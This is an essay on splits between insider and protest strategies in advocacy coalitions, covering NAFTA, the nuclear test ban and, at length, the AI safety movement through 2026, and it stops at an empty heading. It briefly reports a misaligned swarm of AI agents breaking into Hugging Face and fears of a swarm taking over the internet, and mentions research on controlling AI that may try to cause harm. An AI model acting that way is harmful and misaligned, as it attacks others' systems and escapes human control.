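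Seven national groups, including the World Wildlife Fund and the National Wildlife Federation, wrote to the administration on 4 May 1993 pledging to endorse NAFTA if it gained sufficient environmental protections, according to Animal People's *Animal and habitat protection groups split on North American Free Trade Agreement*. Five of them endorsed it on 15 September, relying on the text of the side agreement and on reported verbal promises from the administration. Defenders of Wildlife decided the protections were not good enough and joined the opponents. The seventh group, the Nature Conservancy, took no part in the endorsement.

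The five accepted much less than they might have expected. Kelly, who reviewed the side agreement at the time, found it weaker than the American and Mexican governments' opening positions, partly because Canada was so reluctant. By endorsing it, the five gave up their main leverage, the threat to oppose NAFTA.

The Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace and about 300 local groups opposed NAFTA. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued with two of them to make the government study the agreement's environmental effects. They won in June 1993 and lost on appeal in September. Hogenboom (1995) found a similar split between moderate and critical groups in all three NAFTA countries, so personal rivalries or the comforts of life in Washington are less likely to explain the American split.

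The House approved NAFTA on 17 November 1993 by 234 votes to 200. Under a side agreement, citizens could complain to a new commission that a country was failing to enforce its own environmental laws. The commission could publish a record of the facts, but only a government could start the process that might lead to fines, and none ever did.

Observers with opposite sympathies agreed that NAFTA's environmental provisions would change little. *NAFTA's Green Accords* (Taylor, 1993) was written for a free-trade think tank to reassure conservatives that the environmental language was mostly harmless to them. Audley studied eleven national environmental groups and concluded that they had won procedural changes but left untouched the assumption that trade policy exists to promote growth. Kim and Cargas (1993), in *The Environmental Side Agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement*, correctly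 called the provisions unprecedented, since earlier trade deals contained little comparable.

The five groups could arguably have won more by waiting. If 17 of the 234 members who voted for NAFTA had switched, the bill would have failed on a tie. In the last weeks before the vote, the White House won support with favours to growers of sugar, citrus fruit and vegetables, and Mexico accepted new terms on sugar. Holdouts were thus still winning concessions two months after the environmental groups had endorsed the deal. But stronger enforcement would have needed Canada's consent as well as Mexico's, and Canada had been the obstacle throughout.

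The groups also had no good fallback. If NAFTA had failed, the pollution along the Mexican border would have remained, with no commission and no new bank to pay for sewage works. If it had passed over their united opposition, they might have got nothing. Their later conduct suggests they were disappointed, though. When Clinton asked Congress in 1997 for authority to negotiate new trade deals, several groups that had backed NAFTA were preparing to oppose him unless he gave the environment more weight.

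The White House's vote counts would be the best evidence on this case. If they show that 17 or more members would have voted no without the environmental groups' endorsement, the groups got too little in return for it. If they show only two or three, the critics were asking the groups to use leverage they did not have. Records of what the Canadian cabinet was prepared to accept would show whether a stronger text was possible. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 put environmental duties in its main text, under the same dispute process as its trade rules, but what the three governments accepted then is weak evidence of what they would have accepted in 1993.

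### Scientists and the nuclear test ban

Physicists who advised the American government on nuclear weapons knew that dissent was risky. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. His career as an adviser ended in 1954 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, President Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House. Some of its members, including Hans Bethe, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, used their positions to argue for limits on the arms race.

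The scientists' access to government produced results quickly. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most secret tests. Negotiations for a test ban opened that autumn, and the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing until 1961.

Other scientists worked in public. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling began an appeal to end all nuclear testing, and 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Campaigners in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth and eventually gathered 300,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* reports that the teeth, collected more than a thousand miles from the Nevada test site, contained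 significantly more radioactive strontium after periods of heavy testing.

The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. It ended most of the fallout that had alarmed parents, but it did little to slow weapons development. The United States carried out well over half of its tests after the treaty.

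The historian Paul Rubinson argues that the inside scientists gave up their principles for influence. His dissertation, *Containing science*, describes how the government questioned the loyalty of scientists who made moral arguments and countered those who made technical arguments by promoting experts with opposing views. On the test ban, he claims that scientists who had begun with moral objections found that they had to uphold nuclear deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents attack, to be heard. They could argue that a ban was safe for American security because the country could detect cheating, but not that the weapons were wrong.

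This approach made the case for a ban depend on detection, so any new doubt about detection weakened that case. In January 1959 American officials released data suggesting that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues argued that the Soviet Union could muffle tests in large caverns. Senators then heard eminent physicists on both sides and had no way to judge between them.

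The words "had to" in Rubinson's claim are harder to support. Advisers may have kept quiet about their doubts to stay in the room, which would be close to co-optation. Or presidents may have chosen advisers who already believed in deterrence and so gave up nothing. Kistiakowsky had helped build the atomic bomb and had worked on missiles, so he was hardly a pacifist when he reached the White House. Probably both things happened, to different people, and the scientists' private letters could help show which happened to whom. If an adviser's letters became more cautious after his appointment, or stayed more radical than his official advice, that would support Rubinson. If his views were the same throughout, the government had picked someone it agreed with.

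The government could also easily withdraw this access. When some leading scientists publicly opposed government policy during the Vietnam War, President Nixon's administration dismantled the whole advisory system, according to *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*.

Pauling's side probably could not have won a complete ban in 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year of Soviet territory for underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The American military chiefs supported the limited treaty only after Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests. Later history also suggests that the obstacles were serious. Governments agreed a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and *The CTBT* (Mackby, 2014) still described efforts to revive it.

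But the limited treaty may have made a complete one harder to win. Most people who protested against testing were worried about fallout, so they had less reason to protest once the tests went underground. The campaign faded soon after 1963. If the treaty caused this, the insiders' deal removed the public pressure that a stronger treaty would have needed. Polls and newspaper coverage from before and after August 1963 could test this explanation. A sudden fall in concern that autumn would support it, whereas a gradual fall from 1965 would suggest that the Vietnam War had drawn campaigners away.

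It is also unclear how much credit each wing deserves for the 1963 treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Once More Into the Breach* says that Pauling and thousands of other scientists helped make it possible, while *Containing science* describes the scientists' campaigns over the whole Cold War as a series of defeats. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments and might have led them to a treaty with less help from either wing.

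### Whose consent the critics needed

The critics did best where their fallback did not require the consent of the people who were refusing them. State attorneys general could sue cigarette makers whatever Congress did, so campaigners who refused the 1997 deal still had a way to hurt the industry. Climate critics could fall back on the EPA, which could regulate emissions without a new law, but only while the president was willing and the courts agreed. Opponents of the NAFTA side agreement had no comparable route, since no court or agency could write environmental duties into a treaty. Pauling's supporters could not stop underground tests without persuading the governments conducting them.

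The insiders also differed in how easily they could walk away. Myers would have kept his job and his cause if the tobacco talks had failed, whereas the environmental leaders in USCAP had staked their strategy on the partnership. When a company drafts a bill, as Anthropic has done for AI, its allies' bargaining power likewise depends on whether they could oppose the bill without losing too much.

Predictions recorded at the time are some of the best evidence about such deals, because nobody could adjust them afterwards. Supporters of the tobacco settlement said in 1997 that keeping the right to sue would be a hollow victory, but within seventeen months the companies had agreed to pay the states some $242 billion without gaining protection from smokers' lawsuits. USCAP's members expected companies to win over Republican senators, but the companies won over none. Critics also made doubtful claims.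 Some on the environmental left believed that the BP oil spill could have set off a mass movement if USCAP had not been in the way, but Skocpol found it implausible that anyone could have organised widespread protests in a few weeks with no preparation.

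## The AI safety dispute over protest and inside work

The AI safety coalition had researchers inside companies and advisers close to governments for years before it had protesters. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory stopped. YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities found 51 percent support when it repeated the poll.

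Quiet diplomacy achieved more that year. After several meetings with safety advocates, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up a British institute to test advanced AI models and invited governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park in November. Leicht explains why this worked in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*. Politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI, and the few experts who could explain it were able to include their warnings in the explanation. By 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject, and many Republicans saw AI safety as a Democratic cause. The 2025 summit in Paris dropped "safety" from its title, and President Trump rescinded the order on AI that President Biden had signed in 2023.

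Those who favour protest agree that private briefings are no longer enough. They disagree with Leicht about what should come next.

### The protest groups and their splits

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. PauseAI lists coordinated protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and a June 2025 demonstration outside the London office of Google DeepMind, which it accused of breaking its safety commitments. National groups run their own campaigns. Holly Elmore, who came to AI from animal advocacy, runs the American group, PauseAI US.

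Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Elmore told Fortune, "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). They launched Stop AI in 2024. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two others for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. That autumn Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that the strike drew press coverage but no response from the company.

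Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind, told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that activists have to come back every day and be annoying. He later organised Stop the AI Race.

| Group | Main demand | Tactics | Attitude to company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause, ultimately through a treaty | Lawful protest and letters to politicians | Criticises what they do, not their character |
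| PauseAI US | A pause | Lawful protest and lobbying | Elmore publicly shames people who join AI companies |
| Stop AI | No superintelligence | Blockades and hunger strikes | Confronts them at their offices |
| Stop the AI Race | Company heads promise to pause if their rivals do | Marches and rallies | Appeals to chief executives |

By the start of September 2026 PauseAI had publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US. This was a schism in the strict sense, over how to treat opponents rather than over tactics or demands, since both groups wanted a pause and obeyed the law. When Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic, Elmore publicly commented "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore accused several respected figures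 in AI safety of selling out, including her host. PauseAI said that attacks on character were incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence and would put off people who might still change their minds.

The argument under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* did not divide neatly into moderates and radicals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, said that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the group's name. Other critics of the AI companies thought PauseAI's reasoning was bad, because people have to judge one another's character to decide whom to trust. One commenter blamed funders, saying the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused money to all advocacy groups and to anything resembling a call for violence, defined so broadly that it covered jokes by fictional characters.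 The commenter said this had made PauseAI anxious not to offend anyone. That is one person's reading, but it describes the kind of dependence on funders that Francis found in the early NAACP.

Another commenter suggested that Elmore drop the PauseAI name and start a separate organisation with a more polemical name. This is sensible advice if the aim is a positive flank effect. Few voters or legislators will notice that PauseAI and PauseAI US have fallen out, so either can still damage the other's reputation, and neither gains much from the contrast between them.

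### Violence and how the groups responded

In November 2025, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and the company told employees to shelter in place. Members of Stop AI had gone to his flat, found it empty and unlocked, and warned the police and AI companies that he might be dangerous. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside the company's headquarters. He was reportedly carrying a document that listed AI executives' names and home addresses. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. Within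 two days police also arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house.

Five days after the firebombing, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes this as part of a wider rise in threats. In September people ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on the masses to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). In November Dutch police arrested hundreds of people at a protest against a Microsoft data centre (Tom's Hardware, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*). A separate coalition, Stop Dirty Data Centers, organised that protest and wants to halt the expansion of AI data centres.

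Only the Kirchner and Altman cases have a known link to AI safety protest groups. In the Altman case the link is a chat server that anyone could join.

PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman at once. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls such acts morally wrong and contrary to the group's aims. PauseAI counts property damage as violence, a stricter standard than most protest movements use. Groups that do not protest have also distanced themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down.

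Many people outside the field reacted differently. Some Reddit and Instagram users praised the firebombing and asked how to contribute to bail. Transformer suggests that a better-organised movement would give angry people something else to do. That is plausible, but the Altman suspect had already found a peaceful organisation's chat server. If he threw the bottle, being able to talk to its members was not enough to stop him. The case does not refute the theory, though, because reading messages is not the same as having a job to do in a campaign.

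Companies may not distinguish between the groups as carefully as the groups do themselves. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists. Anthropic has good reason to monitor people who threaten its staff. But a system that covers activists in general would put the peaceful ones on the same list, and they might then wonder what they had gained by expelling the others.

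### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Leicht makes several arguments in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), and events since then have tested some of them.

A movement forms around a specific demand and treats any change as a betrayal, but the right policy on AI keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be campaigning for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. AI safety leaders who change course can't justify it that way, because there is no agreed measure of whether the risk of extinction is falling.

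Leicht also expects other causes to take the movement over. Jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies motivate far more people than loss of control over AI does. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly supported him. Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights organisations, held a national walkout on 20 October. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race as a partner, beside the Women's March, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Outside OpenAI, some of the signs were about data centres' use of water, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). But the walkout's demand was to freeze AI development, so organisations that had never worked on extinction had adopted a demand close to the AI safety groups' own, the opposite of what he feared.

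He also argues that politicians care about 5,000 activists as a sign of what millions of other voters feel, not for their own votes. The sign loses its value if a few donors paid to produce it. He thinks the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a federal freeze on state AI laws in 2025 because the opposition, led by figures such as Steve Bannon, was obviously real. PauseAI's part in that fight was so small that the freeze's supporters could not use it to discredit the rest of the opposition.

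Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if audiences see the two as distinct, but he thinks audiences will not do so here because the same funders would support both. If he is right, the attack on Altman should have hurt moderate advocates badly. Three months later, Illinois enacted its audit law, a stronger measure than California or New York had passed. The attack did not stop the moderates from winning there, though legislators might have gone further without it, and the effect may be worse in Washington.

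Leicht recommends narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency, rather than one broad movement. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on AI-generated sexual images of children. Such groups can help with safety bills without the public associating them mainly with extinction.

### Elmore's and PauseAI's case for one

Elmore made her case in 2023, before most of the protests. She thought the coalition was using only half the available tactics, and compared it with animal advocacy, where the Good Food Institute welcomes the meat company Tyson's investment in alternatives, the Humane League campaigns against Tyson, and more radical activists break into farms. A company has more reason to deal with the polite groups because the others exist. She also warned that people who depend on AI companies for salaries or access to their models would come to share the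 companies' assumptions.

She chose a pause as the demand partly because it is hard to misunderstand. A politician who half-remembers a briefing on alignment may end up supporting something useless, or even further research that makes AI more powerful, while one who half-remembers "pause" will still want to slow down. A pause also requires companies to prove that their systems are safe, instead of requiring critics to prove that they are dangerous. Her biggest worry was that the issue would become partisan. If Trump adopted the slogan, she wrote, his opponents might turn against a pause overnight.

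Da Rui and Fournes define PauseAI's role more narrowly, using the strategist Bill Moyer's theory of social movements. Moyer argues that a movement needs four kinds of people: citizens who accept the cause as normal, reformers who work within institutions, rebels who force the issue onto the agenda, and change agents who organise everyone else. Da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI to be the change agent and to leave drafting laws to ControlAI and MIRI. They do not want it to be a rebel, because companies are already trying to portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs, and an organiser with that reputation would scare off ordinary supporters.

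They also answer Leicht's point about demands. They say a movement needs a single clear demand, but a pause is only a means, and PauseAI would support a better means if one appeared. Leicht thinks movements can't make that switch, and PauseAI has not yet had to try. A demand for a treaty goes out of date more slowly than the 2023 letter's reference to GPT-4, but it gives state legislators nothing to vote on in the near term.

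ControlAI's lobbyists talk about extinction in private meetings, which complicates the choice between expert lobbying and a popular movement. Alfour (2026) says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that people had advised the group to stick to current issues, but that most of the more than 150 British lawmakers it briefed in little over a year backed its campaign. So officials are harder to scare off than cautious insiders assumed. But lawmakers who met ControlAI were probably more sympathetic than those who ignored its emails.

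### The analogy with genetically modified crops

Supporters of AI protest sometimes point to the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. American GM soya reached European ports in 1996. Greenpeace blocked shipments, activists tore up trial fields, and Friends of the Earth lobbied. By the end of 1998 the European Union had stopped approving new GM crops, and it approved none until 2004. British supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their own products. These changes came in about three years, even though the companies had far more money than the campaigners and no one had shown that the crops had made people ill.

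The AI safety movement has real similarities to the campaign against GM crops. In that campaign, a small number of activists turned vague public unease into policy, and the radical groups did not obviously ruin the respectable ones. In September 2000 a Norfolk jury cleared Greenpeace's British director and 27 others of criminal damage to a field of GM maize.

But the campaigners had advantages that AI protesters lack. In March 1996, after years of saying that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, so shoppers did not trust official reassurance about food. Shoppers could also easily avoid GM products, because shops sold ordinary soya too, and supermarkets competed to reassure them. People who dislike AI often depend on it at work, and cancelling a subscription has little effect on a company that sells mainly to businesses.

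The biggest difference is that campaigners against GM crops could win in Europe alone. Europe kept most GM crops out of its fields, and Europeans who wanted to avoid GM food largely got what they wanted, even though farmers in the Americas planted the crops on a huge scale. A European pause in AI would still leave Europeans exposed to a dangerous system built in California or China. The analogy therefore supports the claim that protest can produce a regional moratorium quickly, but provides little evidence about the worldwide one that PauseAI wants.

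The campaign against GM crops also gives some support to Leicht's position. It succeeded even though most scientists came to think that the approved crops were as safe to eat as conventional ones, so its success did not depend on whether it was right. A movement that can stop a technology may be just as able to block a useful compromise.

### Shlegeris's case for working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he uses "radicals" for people who seek costly restrictions on AI and "moderates" for people who, like him, look for cheap precautions that companies might accept. He compares how the two kinds of work affect people's thinking, not how much they achieve.

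Moderates talk mostly to company staff who know the subject and will notice a weak argument, so moderates have to learn the details and often change their minds. Radicals talk mainly to politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to win, which rewards confidence and slogans. Shlegeris says these benefits to moderates do not prove that they have the better strategy. He also says that he is excited about many radical projects, and that working inside an AI company, which he does not do, carries serious risks of its own.

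Yudkowsky replied that moderates had been badly wrong. He cited work at Open Philanthropy that estimated human-level AI would arrive around 2050, and said that moderates tend to believe whatever sounds reasonable to their friends. Others corrected his description of one of the reports he attacked, and pointed out that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still use moderate tactics.

Two other objections, both in the discussion thread *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, are stronger. The first is that moderates may think more clearly only because they ask easier questions. A company's engineers can tell whether a monitoring technique works, but nobody can quickly test a plan to change how the world governs AI. The second is that friendship biases people even when money doesn't. Someone who has lunch with a company's researchers every week will find it harder to conclude that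 their work is harmful. ACT UP's treatment activists faced the same accusation.

When asked what his approach had changed, Shlegeris pointed to companies, including Google DeepMind, that now research his methods and to some extent plan to use them. This is real influence, but the companies had little reason to resist it. State legislation is a harder test of whether moderates can get costly precautions.

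### Three state bills

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024 by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the coalition's first big legislative fight. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and undergo yearly outside audits. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode were among its sponsors, PauseAI US campaigned for it, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter of support. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

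Anthropic took a position in between. In July 2024 it asked for changes to the bill, mainly that the state penalise companies for harm rather than for failing to take precautions. In August Wiener limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred and dropped a proposed new regulator. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of their use.

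| Bill | Support within the coalition | Anthropic's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode, PauseAI US | Asked for changes, then gave qualified approval | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Encode, Secure AI Project | Endorsed it | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Encode, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | A co-founder criticised the first version; the company welcomed the final law | Signed in December 2025, after the governor weakened it |

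Advocates drew opposite conclusions from the veto. Some took it as proof that companies would fight any law that mattered, so moderation had achieved nothing and only public pressure would help. Wiener and his allies instead introduced SB 53, which relied on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and it became law. Leicht had advised against this kind of fight because he thought state laws were too weak to affect how advanced AI develops, and that opponents would blame the coalition for every start-up such laws hurt.

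Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly in June 2025 that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and could threaten smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that it applied only to the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul then insisted on an amendment that weakened the bill.

The coalition's dispute over protest seems not to have changed the text of any of the three bills. Protest groups and lobbyists supported SB 1047 together, and no legislator is on record as weakening a bill because of what protesters did. The disagreement about companies mattered more. Several of the August 2024 amendments matched Anthropic's requests, so a member of the coalition, or at least a firm that many of its members then trusted, helped remove provisions that other members wanted. In New York, Clark's criticism helped the bill's opponents, but the rest of the industry was also pressing Hochul,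 and she might have made the same changes without him.

### Donors, jobs and members

The protest groups Gamson studied mostly relied on their members for resources. The AI safety coalition has few members and relies on a handful of donors, so a split can affect it differently.

Some of those donors are also tied to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor to Coefficient Giving, took part in it. Protest groups have received comparatively little. PauseAI's leaders warned that its money would run out in October 2026, and *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that the British branch had no funding of its own beyond the middle of the year. A donor who dislikes a faction can close it without a public argument, and researchers who look only for walkouts would miss this.

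People, like money, move easily between the coalition's parts. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, where his wife Daniela Amodei is president. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, started a research nonprofit and then became head of safety at the American government's AI institute. Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to its British counterpart. *Have we already lost?* estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill. These ties let insiders move quickly, but they also make it hard to break with a company, because critics may be denouncing a former colleague, a friend or a future employer. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore predicts that effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that many of these people come from, will split into a camp that supports the AI industry and one that opposes it.

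AI safety protests have been small. Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people came to the September rally. About as many stood outside OpenAI during the October walkout, although activists also gathered in some 50 other cities and campuses. PauseAI UK's November march in London drew hundreds, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. By comparison, the nuclear freeze rally of June 1982 drew perhaps a million. Pho notes that AI safety advocates describe the danger as urgent, yet few of them will consider drastic measures.

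Because the AI safety coalition is small, some of the usual harms of a split, such as losing a mass membership, matter less. It can still lose the trust of the few dozen officials and journalists who know its leading figures by name. Like the officials who dealt with ACT UP, these people can tell the factions apart, which helps the moderates, but they also hear the factions' accusations against each other.

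### Election spending

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By spring 2026 the network claimed to have raised $140 million, more than 200 times what PauseAI had ever spent.

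Its main rival is Public First Action, which Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, set up to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, which made the coalition's strongest electoral organisation dependent on a company that other members want to restrain. It therefore meets the condition of a shared demand, on transparency laws, much better than the condition of independence.

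The early results were mixed. In North Carolina's March primary, a committee linked to Public First Action spent more than $1 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, a critic of data centres. Money from Anthropic helped defeat a candidate many opponents of the AI industry preferred. In Illinois, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won her primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his.

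Leading the Future had already chosen Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Its advertisements attacked his past work for the software company Palantir, which had contracts with immigration authorities, rather than his AI law. Attacking one sponsor is meant to warn others, and the warning can work even if voters never hear about AI.

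The number of winners each group backed in November is a poor measure of its influence. Super PACs back many candidates who would have won anyway, and a victory based on advertisements about immigration doesn't show what voters think of AI. A better test is to compare legislators who received financial support, or faced a well-funded attack, with similar legislators who did not, and see which sponsor AI bills in 2027.

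## The 2026 break over Anthropic

For most of its history, Anthropic was the AI company that safety advocates could work with. It backed California's SB 53 when no other major developer would, and it gave $20 million to the coalition's main election group. By the end of November 2026, the leaders of several safety organisations had signed a statement calling the company unsafe, and protesters had gathered outside its headquarters. The dispute began when Anthropic withdrew a promise, and it peaked over a bill the company wrote. The promise and the bill both have public texts that can be compared, so it is easier to look for influence here than in the coalition's arguments over protest.

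### The February policy change

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need before building or releasing more capable models, and committed the company to pausing if the safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company issued a third version, which dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that carry on, and the world may end up no safer. But every other company can say the same, and if each waits for the rest, none stops. A promise to pause also matters only when keeping it hurts the company, and a company that withdraws the promise early never has to keep it under those conditions.

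### The FRONTIER Act

Meanwhile, Congress was working on its own rules. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept an AI bill that overrode state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had motivated her to support this one. Alarm over the model may therefore have helped federal regulation as much as Anthropic's lobbying did.

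The draft offered the industry a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could override three state laws on developers of frontier AI (the most capable models). In return, the largest developers would have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, issue a safety report before deploying a new frontier model, and report accidents to a centre in the Commerce Department. Roll Call also quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called preemption of state laws a "non-starter".

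On 23 July Obernolte introduced the parts on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

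Some groups that disliked preemption were prepared to discuss a federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* listed the minimum conditions for such a law and explained why the question had become urgent. In June the Trump administration had effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. LawAI objected that officials were using powers not designed for AI and giving the company no due process, and it wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

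### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development, on the weekend of 12 and 13 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was as badly misaligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

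He proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that somebody can verify what the companies promise.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

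Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean a halt to training. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and that extra time had only now become useful. PauseAI's members would dispute his claim about 2023, but for the first time the head of a leading company was asking for a step in the direction they wanted.

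The essay changed the kind of promise Anthropic was making. In February the company had stopped promising to pause on its own. In September it asked the whole industry to slow down together, and the only step it promised to take regardless of what its rivals did was to let evaluators in. That is a real concession, because an evaluator inside the company may see things it would rather hide, but Anthropic still decides whether to stop.

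Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the companies police themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that froze the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic, so its rivals' support for the idea is slightly better evidence of sincerity than its own.

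On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Amodei later wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The coalition had influenced the agenda on a scale that few of its members had expected, but nobody has the power to enforce a voluntary accord. Anthropic annoyed some of its friends by saying that "you can't do safety from second place".

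### The leaked draft bill

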